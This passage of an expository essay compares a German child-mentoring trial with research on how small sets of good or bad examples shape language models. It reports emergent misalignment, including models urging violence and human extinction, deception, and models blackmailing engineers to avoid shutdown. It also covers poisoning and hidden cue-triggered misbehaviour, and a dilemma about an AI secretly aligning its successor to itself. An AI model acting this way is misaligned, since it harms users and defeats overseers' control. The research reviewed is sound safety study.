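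The combined effect is larger than any of the three separate effects because averaging the measures cancels out some of the noise in each. More noise cancels when the measures are less closely related, so the table also gives a rough idea of whether they measure the same thing. The three separate effects average 0.18. For this to become 0.29 SD on the combined score, the average of the three measures must have an SD of about 0.18 ÷ 0.29 = 0.62. That SD would be 1 if the measures always rose and fell together and 0.58 if they were unrelated, so the correlation between them must be below 0.1 on average. A child who gave away more stars was hardly any more likely to trust people, or to seem considerate to their mother. Short tests are noisy, which would hide some of the connection, but the combined score is better understood as a total of three fairly separate things than as a measure of one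 trait.

Children from better-off families scored 0.23 SD higher on prosociality than the controls, who were not offered a mentor. Children who were offered one caught up, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the better-off children. The gap was small to begin with, so closing it took only a modest improvement.

Two years after the programme ended, the mentored children were still 0.22 SD more prosocial than the controls, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.42. Over those two years, all the groups had become more prosocial, by 0.44 SD on average. At that rate, a gain of 0.27 SD equals about 15 months of growing up. The comparison is approximate because the children played for money instead of toys when they were older, which may have changed how much they gave.

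### How much for 92 hours?

Children who got a mentor met them 23 times on average, for a total of about 92 hours. A child who sleeps ten hours a night is awake for about 5,100 hours a year, so the mentor was with them for 1.8 per cent of that time. When the children who never got a mentor are included, the average falls to 17 meetings, or about 68 hours.

The 0.27 SD belongs with the smaller of these doses, because it is the effect of an offer. Kosse and colleagues estimate that the effect on children who actually got a mentor was 0.40 SD. The size of both effects is easier to judge from the chance that a random child from one group outscores a random child from the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance is the share of the curve that lies below

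effect in SD ÷ √2

If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.27 SD means that a randomly chosen child offered a mentor would outscore a randomly chosen control child 58 per cent of the time. The figure would be 50 per cent if there were no effect, and 61 per cent for an effect of 0.40 SD.

That is a large effect for mentoring that took up 2 per cent of a child's waking hours, and it is in the same range as the better results from Big Brothers Big Sisters. But whether a child had been offered a mentor accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the variation in prosociality among the children in the trial.

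The effect can't be proportional to time. If every waking hour did as much as an hour with a mentor, a year would change a child by 0.40 ÷ 0.018 = 22 SD, which is implausibly large. Either the first few dozen hours with a new adult produce most of the effect, or hours with a mentor were unlike most of the child's other hours. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Things like conversation, board games and shared snacks made up 95 per cent of mentors' activities with the child, but 42 per cent of what mothers and children did in an afternoon. A mentor therefore probably provided well over 2 per cent of the close attention a child received.

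Abeler and colleagues found no significant link between the number of meetings children had with their mentors and their later honesty. This result is inconclusive because the comparison included only 102 mentored children, and those with more difficulties tended to see their mentors more, which could hide a benefit of extra meetings.

### Was it the mentor's example?

Kosse and colleagues also tried to explain the programme's effect. They credit about 40 per cent of it to contact with a highly prosocial role model and 20 per cent to more time in close interaction, and leave the other 40 per cent unexplained. For this mediation analysis, they estimated how strongly children's prosociality was related to that of the adults close to them, and multiplied the result by how much the programme had changed the adults in the child's life. They did the same for close interaction.

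The 40 per cent is much less certain than the 0.27 SD because, as with the quality of care in Bucharest, nobody randomised how generous a child's mentor was. The volunteers were also young, well educated and new to the child, and any of these might have mattered. The estimate is partly based on applying the link between mothers and their own children to mentors, who, unlike mothers, don't share genes or a home with the child.

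The share of the effect credited to the role model also depends on how much weight a mentor gets compared with a mother. Kosse and colleagues weighted the two by how good each adult said the relationship was, which gave the mentor slightly more than half on average. Results were similar when they set the mentor's weight at 40 or 60 per cent. But if they had weighted the adults by their share of the child's waking hours, giving the mentor about 2 per cent, the role model's share of the effect would have been no more than about 2 per cent. Their estimate may well be closer to the truth, since a child can admire someone they seldom see, but the data do not show which weighting is right.

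The mentors may have been less exceptional than the analysis assumes. They scored 1.7 SD higher than the low-status mothers on prosociality, but part of that score was measured differently for the two groups. It used the share of mothers' leisure activities that were altruistic, such as helping a friend, and the share of mentors' reasons for volunteering that were altruistic. People who have just signed up to help a child will naturally score well on the measure used for mentors. On standard survey questions, Abeler and colleagues found the mentors only 0.31 SD more trusting than the mothers and 0.21 SD more altruistic.

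The programme had no significant effect on children's patience or willingness to take risks, and the mentors did not differ significantly from the mothers in either trait. This also fits the idea that children copied their mentors. A better test would randomly assign children to mentors who differ in generosity but do the same activities with them.

### Honesty four years later

About four years after the programme, when the children were 12 or 13, interviewers visited 394 of them at home to test their honesty. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it in private, and then entered on a computer whether the prediction had been right. A "yes" earned 2.50 euros, more than half the average weekly pocket money. Only the child knew the prediction, so nobody could detect a lie.

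An honest group would say "yes" about 17 per cent of the time, since one prediction in six comes true. In fact 65 per cent of the controls did, and 54 per cent of the children who had been offered a mentor. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the share of children with a wrong prediction who claimed a right one is

(share saying "yes" − 16.7) ÷ (100 − 16.7)

which comes to 58 per cent of the controls and 44 per cent of the mentoring group.

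This is better evidence of a change in values than the trust questions, and in one respect better than the star games, because the interviewer couldn't see whether a child was lying and the child had less reason to perform. But each child rolled the die only once. The margin of error around the 11-point difference runs from about 1 point to 21. Adjusting for the interviewer and the groups used in the lottery reduced the difference to 10 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Even on the central estimate, more than two in five of the mentored children who guessed wrong lied about it.

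Both results depend on the same lottery, so this one does not independently confirm the first. If the 212 children were by chance slightly better-natured than the controls, both results would be too favourable. This is less likely because the two groups had similar prosociality scores before the programme began.

### A different school

At about ten, German children usually move to either an academic secondary school, which leads to university entrance, or a more vocational one. Teachers recommend a school type, but parents in Bonn and Cologne can ignore the recommendation. In *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions*, Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2026) report that children offered a mentor were 20 per cent more likely to enter the academic track. An earlier version (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2020) puts the difference at 11 percentage points, with about half of the control group in the academic track.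 The difference was still 10 points five years later.

The children's grades did not improve significantly, but among children with the same primary-school grades, sex and age, those offered a mentor were 11 percentage points more likely to go to an academic school. They were no more likely than controls to repeat a year or move down to the vocational track later, so the mentors do not seem to have pushed children into schools that were too hard for them.

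Falk and colleagues attribute about a third of the effect to better recommendations from teachers and two thirds to decisions by parents. Parents became more willing to follow a recommendation for the academic track and to overrule one against it. This split has some of the same weakness as the mediation analysis, because children who get different recommendations also differ in other ways. But if it is roughly right, most of the benefit did not require the child to change. All the mentors had been to academic schools, and a mother who saw one every week may have found it easier to imagine her own child there. The timing also helped, because the mentors arrived a year or two before a decision that few families later reverse.

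In an interview with Gysi, *Exposure to a prosocial role model shows strong effects*, Kosse said the data confirmed that the team had chosen the most sensitive period for children's social development. The trial cannot show that, because all the children were about the same age. The programme did come at a good moment for their schooling, but the age at which the schooling decision is made is enough to explain that.

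### Ordinary families

The families volunteered for the trial, and parents who reply to a letter about mentoring may be unusually willing to let another adult into their child's life. When Kosse and colleagues reweighted their results to resemble German families in general, the effect on prosociality rose slightly, to 0.32 SD. Reweighting can adjust for income, education and the mother's prosociality, but not for whatever led one family in nine to reply. The mentors were volunteers too. The team wrote to every student at the universities of Bonn and Cologne to find about 200, and BOLD's *Do children benefit from older mentors?* points out that rural areas have fewer students to recruit.

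Low socio-economic status in this trial was also very different from the maltreatment in the British twin study or the neglect in Romanian institutions. The definition included children of well-paid, well-educated single mothers. The researchers did not select children for abuse or neglect, and most had probably experienced neither.

Most of these children had not grown up with a bad moral example either. The mothers in the disadvantaged group were only 0.16 SD less prosocial than the better-off mothers, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both groups, mothers in the trial scored 0.30 SD higher than German mothers of children the same age. A typical mentor was therefore an additional kind adult for a child who already had one at home.

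The children of less prosocial mothers gained more from mentoring. Kosse and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of about 0.51 SD for a child whose mother was one SD below the trial average, and 0.09 SD for a child whose mother was one SD above it. The honesty test showed a similar pattern, with the largest difference among children whose parents were least warm. This resembles a buffering effect and suggests that a good example matters more to children who have few of them. But the trial did not randomise mothers' prosociality, and one SD below the trial average is only about 0.7 SD below the national average. Few of these children are likely to have had parents who taught them to cheat or hurt people, so the trial does not show how 92 hours with a kind student would affect a child who did.

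## Small sets of good or bad examples in AI fine-tuning

In the German trial, children who spent about 2 per cent of their waking hours with a kind student became somewhat more generous and trusting. A hopeful argument about AI starts from cases like this:

1. People often acquire decent values from a mixture of good and bad influences.
2. A small amount of good guidance can be enough, even if most other influences are poor.
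3. Training a language model resembles the way people acquire their values.
4. So a model that learns mostly from flawed text can still end up with good values.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is less certain, because the trials of supportive adults did not test it in bad conditions. Most of the German children already had a kind mother, and the Romanian children in foster care had left the institution. AI researchers disagree about premise 3, but they can test premise 2 directly on models.

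### The argument and its critics

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have urged their colleagues to study how people come to care about others. People are the only known broadly intelligent beings that often have real concern for others, sometimes even for animals that can do nothing in return. Some process in the brain must produce that concern, so such a process is possible, while many theoretical schemes for a safe AI may not be. Evolution shaped how children learn, but each child still has to build its own values, so a developer might be able to copy the learning process without repeating evolution.

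This is an argument about where to look for ideas, not a claim that a little kindness is enough. Critics reply that the human process may depend on conditions an AI will not share. For example, people have roughly similar power, and a person who had always been able to crush any opponent might never have learned to consider others. Supporters answer that nobody understands the process well enough to know which conditions it needs. That is a fair defence of the research, but it weakens the conclusion about language models, because it means nobody knows whether training a model meets those conditions.

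Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn as a brain does, objects more directly in part 12 of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (last revised January 2026). He thinks good values come from innate social drives combined with life experience, so a loving home works only on a learner that already has those drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm rules, and some of those attempts ended in terrible injuries. Byrnes also quotes an older blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argued that children respond to kind parents by becoming kind because natural selection built that response into them. Yudkowsky argued that a programmer who cannot make an AI kind would find it no easier to make one that becomes kind when people treat it well.

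One drive Byrnes has in mind is the wish to be liked and admired. People tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values, and they may deliberately act unlike someone they find annoying. If so, the effect of a good adult's example depends on whether the child admires that adult, and the child may admire a violent classmate instead.

Byrnes thinks upbringing can matter, and he cites the Romanian orphanages as an extreme case. He thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if engineers first gave it human-like social drives, as Jilk and others proposed in 2017. But he doubts this would be practical, since an AI might learn far faster than a family can talk. He also expects such an AI to keep learning after its "childhood", so the wider world would influence it more and more.

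His argument is about systems that do not yet exist. Present language models learn from text written mostly by people with social drives. A model may therefore pick up patterns of considerate behaviour without having such drives itself, which gives premise 3 more support than a comparison with a wolf or a chimpanzee would suggest. But it also picks up patterns of cruelty and fraud from the same text, so much of its behaviour depends on which patterns fine-tuning brings out.

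### How fine-tuning differs from a supportive adult

| | A child with a supportive adult | A language model in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Attachment and social drives | Patterns from a huge collection of text |
| Choice of teacher | The child seeks out adults, and attracts some more than others | Developers choose the examples |
| Fit | The adult responds to what this child does and needs | Developers usually fix the examples in advance |
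| Timing | Years, alongside many other influences | A short stage after pretraining |
| Later restraints | Friends, employers, reputation and the law | Much weaker ones |

The last row matters because good values are not the only reason people behave well. A child with a mediocre upbringing may become a law-abiding adult partly because the neighbours and the police are watching. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems.

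Other differences make a model easier to teach than a child. A model cannot avoid its training examples the way a teenager can avoid a mentor. Developers can also repeat those examples as often as they like and keep out competing influences during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning comes closer than a fixed set of examples to an adult who responds to a particular child, because a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With differences in both directions, the comparison with children cannot show whether a small set of good examples is enough for a model.

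### A thousand good examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that a small set of examples can change a model a great deal. Researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned LLaMA, a large pretrained model that could continue a text but had no training as an assistant. They used 1,000 requests with good answers, about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The requests covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

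Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 new requests. The workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a model with the same pretraining and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. Any current assistant would easily beat all of these systems, so the result now matters only for what it suggests about fine-tuning.

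Small additions could have large effects. After the team added 30 conversations to the 1,000 single answers, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In tests on a smaller model, better answers and more varied requests helped, but increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold brought no clear improvement.

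Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which style of response to use with people. Thirty conversations may be enough to bring out a conversational ability the model already has, though they are far too few to teach it from scratch.

A toy calculation shows how a few examples could change a model's behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model can write in many voices, and the odds that it will answer in a helpful one are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each training example is twice as likely to come from the helpful voice as from the others. If fine-tuning updates the odds by Bayes' rule, each example doubles them. After ten examples they are 1,024 to 99, which makes the helpful voice about 91 per cent likely. Real fine-tuning is messier,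 but if pretraining supplies the voices and fine-tuning only has to choose among them, a tiny fine-tuning set can outweigh a huge pretraining set, whether its examples favour a helpful voice or a cruel one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about values than about style, because the 1,000 examples taught the model to sound like a careful assistant more reliably than to act like one. Only 13 of them showed it how to turn down a harmful request. In a test with 30 sensitive requests, the model responded safely to 80 per cent, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food, the model recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

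### How easily fine-tuning comes undone

If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing abilities, further fine-tuning can select different ones. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to move back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier body of text gets worse in inverse proportion to that text's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with stiffness k₁ and k₂. The same force pulls on both, so the distances they stretch, x₁ and x₂, satisfy

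k₁ × x₁ = k₂ × x₂

and the weaker spring stretches further. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, the disturbance does about 10,000 times as much damage to the model's fit to the fine-tuning set. But the proof treats all the text as one pool, whereas developers train on one set after another. The theory is therefore better as a reason to run experiments than as a precise forecast.

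In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (safe answers in one version, positive film reviews in the other). They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Performance fell quickly and then levelled off. The models trained on the most good examples performed best before this second round of training and worst after it. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

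This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more good guidance gives lasting protection. However, the later training taught the models to give unsafe answers or write negative reviews, so the result could reflect either a return to behavior from pretraining or just successful learning from the new examples. Training on neutral text would have separated these explanations better.

Ji and colleagues also saved models at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each on text that another stage had produced. In all 27 comparisons, prediction error was lower when a model moved back towards an earlier stage. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and text from the earlier stages may simply be easier to predict. The evidence is stronger that fine-tuning is easy to reverse than that models naturally drift back to their pretraining.

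### Six thousand bad examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and others found that a narrow set of bad examples can affect a model's behaviour on other subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the team called "emergent misalignment". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity.

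OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions and counted only answers that were malicious, illegal or unethical.

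Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, so removing only the most outrageous examples would not prevent the problem.

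The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information than a written example. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

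To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. From 2.1 million patterns, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The one with the strongest effect was normally active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because they changed the pattern and observed the effect, this is good evidence that it helps cause the misalignment.

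Their explanation is that a model can predict bad advice more accurately by strengthening a character who would give it, which also strengthens the character's other habits. Hao and Andrews (2026) mention a related finding in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. A generally misaligned model fits a narrow set of bad examples better than a model that is misaligned only on that subject, so ordinary training tends to favour general misalignment.

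*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that treat models like people, such as those based on characters, and looks instead at how similarly the original model internally represents the training data and other material. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. On either account, how bad behaviour spreads depends heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning, much as Zhou and colleagues proposed for good behaviour.

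### How common the effect is

Later research found large differences between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training set. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

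so a behaviour that rises from 20 to 60 per cent of answers scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The table shows the average across all the training sets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 |
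| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change. But the table's highest and lowest scores are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may be why the model hardly changed. The team trained each combination only once, so another run might change the order.

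In this study, models trained on the original insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers on average to eight questions from Betley's research, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is reproducible in GPT-4o but appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Other data can have a much larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Emergent misalignment is real, but its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

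### Mixing in good examples, or adding them afterwards

The closest test of premise 2 is to train a model on good and bad examples together. Wang and colleagues did this with a fixed total of 6,000 examples, varying the proportions. With health advice, misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong and the rest were good. With code, mild misalignment appeared when three quarters of the answers were insecure, despite the good examples in the remaining quarter. At 5 per cent bad data, the tests showed no misbehaviour, but the "toxic" internal pattern was already noticeably stronger. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for an attacker to implant one particular behaviour.

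Another invented calculation suggests why bad answers may count for more than good ones. Suppose a trustworthy adviser gives harmful advice 1 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 40 per cent of the time. One harmful answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is untrustworthy by 40 (0.40 ÷ 0.01). A good answer multiplies them by only 0.61 (0.60 ÷ 0.99), because untrustworthy advisers often give good advice too. Three good answers and one harmful one raise the odds about ninefold. Insecure code might be weaker evidence of untrustworthiness because honest programmers also write it by accident. Nobody has shown that models weigh examples this way, but it would fit the different results for health and code.

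Ordinary conversation may dilute bad examples more effectively. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models whose training data was half bad advice and half general chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18 per cent of its answers. However, the models were fairly small and might not have changed much even without the chat.

Good examples seem to have a much stronger effect when they come after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples, 2 per cent of the number of bad ones, lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent, even though the subject was different.

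There are several reasons to doubt that such a small set really repairs a model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, which stayed aligned even through the second round of bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again, which showed that much of the apparent change in values had been a response to answer length.

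The later training may also make a model forget the bad examples without teaching it anything good. A commenter raised this objection to *Emergent misalignment and realignment*, in which Tennant, Timm and colleagues tried to reverse the effect with positive examples. If the objection is right, ordinary text on any subject might work equally well. Wang's results suggest that the subject matters, at least for removing the original fault. The model later trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one later trained on secure code, although both gave almost entirely acceptable answers elsewhere.

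A corrected model may also misbehave in situations the test does not cover. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Betley's co-author Owain Evans, reports that both dilution and later correction may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite research by Evans and others in which treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A low score after 120 good examples is therefore weaker evidence of good values than it first appears.

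### What makes a small set powerful

The examples' literal content seems to matter less than what they imply about the person giving the answer. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code had no such effect in Betley's experiments when the data presented it as educational. Similar code can imply quite different characters, since a teacher who shows a class a security flaw is doing what the class asked for, while an assistant who slips one into a customer's program is betraying the customer.

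The form of the examples matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to the internal patterns behind misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did cause it, even across different models. Unlike a story about a villain, which a decent narrator could tell, a villainous answer to a user's request is an example of how the assistant itself behaves.

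This suggests that a small set has a strong effect when its examples consistently show one kind of assistant and the model already learned that kind of character in pretraining. Zhou's 1,000 answers, which covered many subjects in a single helpful style, met both conditions, as did the sets of bad advice.

Repetition probably adds to the effect. Zhou and colleagues kept a version of LIMA that had gone through its training set five to ten times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes models that mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so developers could often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In one example, a model was still aligned after 8 steps of training on insecure code but misaligned after 40. In harder cases, the model was still aligned when training stopped at 75 to 87 per cent of full performance on the task.

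### Whether goodness has an advantage

Good examples can also improve a model's behavior on subjects they don't cover. In *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a project for a Harvard course, training on good answers about bioethics also improved a model's answers about environmental policy. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written set of ethical principles. The model became safer even in categories of harm that they had deliberately left out of the examples.

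Anthropic has tried something similar with its own models. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Teaching Claude Why*. According to a summary of the research, *Anthropic teaching Claude why* (2026), training on 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users improved results on a test for this behaviour as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a separate assessment. This supports the idea that a small set can teach something general, although the model had already been through a great deal of other training.

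The results are consistent with a small set of examples having most effect when it agrees with something the model has already learned thoroughly, whether good or bad. About 120 good examples could counteract 6,000 bad ones in GPT-4o, but OpenAI had trained the model extensively to behave well before anyone gave it insecure code, so the good examples were pushing it back towards familiar behaviour. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, a few hundred bad examples were enough to undo thousands of good ones. These results don't show that good behaviour spreads more easily than bad behaviour.

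Researchers could make a fairer comparison by fine-tuning two copies of a model that has had no alignment training, one on good examples and the other on bad ones. The two sets would need to match in number, length and consistency. Researchers could then measure how far each kind of behaviour spreads and how many opposite examples it takes to reverse it.

Earlier safety training also gave only limited protection. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, the normal one and one that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. But when they trained o3-mini with rewards instead of written examples, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

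## Good text within a mostly mixed body of training data

A supportive adult is one of many simultaneous influences on a child. Good text scattered through pretraining data resembles this more closely than a separate fine-tuning stage does, and the size of its effect depends partly on simple arithmetic.

### What 2 per cent of the text can do

In pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the collection contains many stories in which a shopkeeper hands over too much change, and the customer gives it back in 2 per cent of them. If the model gives the honest ending a probability q, its average loss on the ending is

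−0.02 × ln(q) − 0.98 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.02, where it is 0.098. A model that gave honesty a probability of 20 per cent would have a loss of 0.25, so training would lower that probability. When the trained model writes such stories, about 2 customers in 100 will return the money, because the loss gives no extra weight to good endings.

But 2 per cent is an average across all stories about change, and a model can do better than that if the text shows where a story comes from. In the invented collection below, one parish magazine supplies 1 per cent of the stories but almost half of the honest endings.

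| Source | Stories | Honest endings | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parish magazine | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

If every story begins with the name of its source, a model minimizes its loss by learning that customers are honest 90 per cent of the time after the magazine's name and 1.1 per cent of the time after any other. A prompt that starts with the magazine's name will then produce honest customers nine times out of ten, although the share of honest customers in the training text is the same as before. Fine-tuning on a few of the magazine's stories could have a similar effect without the name, by making the magazine's pattern the model's default.

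Most text has no such label, but weaker cues add up. Suppose 90 per cent of the magazine's stories and 5 per cent of the others mention the village church, which is otherwise unrelated to honesty. Then 5,850 stories mention the church, 900 of them from the magazine, and 15 per cent of the 5,850 end honestly. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the figure to 69 per cent. Conduct that is rare overall can therefore become usual in the right context, if the model has learned the pattern and the pattern comes with recognisable cues. If the honest endings had no source, style or subject in common, no prompt could pick them out.

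### One per cent of documents about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a pattern forms around AI itself. A chatbot's prompt usually describes the model as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training text lie and scheme, that description might lead the model to do the same. The team uses "alignment prior" to mean the mixture of good and bad behaviours that a pretrained model draws from when prompted to play a particular character.

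The researchers pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For one model, the researchers removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added invented news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, amounting to about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

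The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these. The other 1,503 dilemmas had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

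| Pretraining text | Dilemmas with matching documents | Dilemmas without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Unlike the Bucharest trial, this experiment tested removing bad influences and adding good ones separately. Removing the bad examples, along with most other text about AI, helped less than adding good ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good ones alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good documents, the AI considers the bad action and decides against it. A model that has read almost nothing about AIs in such situations may have no example of an AI resisting the temptation.

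The good documents were less of a minority than "1 per cent" suggests. They totalled about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, where the team's filter flagged roughly 46 billion tokens as text about AI or about sinister non-human minds. Only a fraction of that text can have shown an AI making a high-stakes choice, so the good documents may have outnumbered all others on that subject.

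Frequency matching could then explain why adding good documents cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent, but not why adding a nearly equal number of bad ones raised it only to 51 per cent. If 45 of every 100 natural passages show the bad choice, adding 400 good passages lowers the bad share to 45 ÷ 500 = 9 per cent. Adding 400 bad passages instead should raise it to 445 ÷ 500 = 89 per cent.

One possible reason is that the rest of the web already favours the decent answer. The model trained on very little text about AI chose the bad action in well under half of the dilemmas, so good documents may have strengthened an existing tendency while bad ones had to counteract it. A model answering at random would choose the bad action half the time. The documents about bad AIs may have taught the model little about which action to choose, and the ordinary model may not have had a firm tendency either way.

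All four models then received the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, while the model with good documents in its training data chose it 9 per cent of the time. About 150,000 of the conversations covered safety, but these mostly concerned users with harmful requests rather than AIs seeking power. Fine-tuning aimed at the same dilemmas might have narrowed the gap.

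Timing also mattered, which the simple arithmetic ignores. In another version, the team added the good documents only at the end of pretraining, where they made up half of the final billion tokens. They were less than a thousandth of all the text the model was trained on. After fine-tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the model trained on about ten times as much good text throughout. This is encouraging for developers, who can add such text to an existing model. But it makes the comparison with childhood looser, since an adult who arrived for the last thousandth of a childhood would be there for only about six days.

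With the good documents, average scores on seven tests of ability fell modestly, by 2 to 4 percentage points. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with good documents throughout scored 55 per cent instead of 66. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because pretraining is expensive and the team trained each version only once.

The larger weakness is the test, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were too weak for a harder trial. The dilemmas without matching documents came from the same question-writing model and had the same format, so the models improved on new problems, but only ones similar to those the documents covered. The team also tried using good documents to prevent emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, and got negative results.

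### Advice, principles and stories

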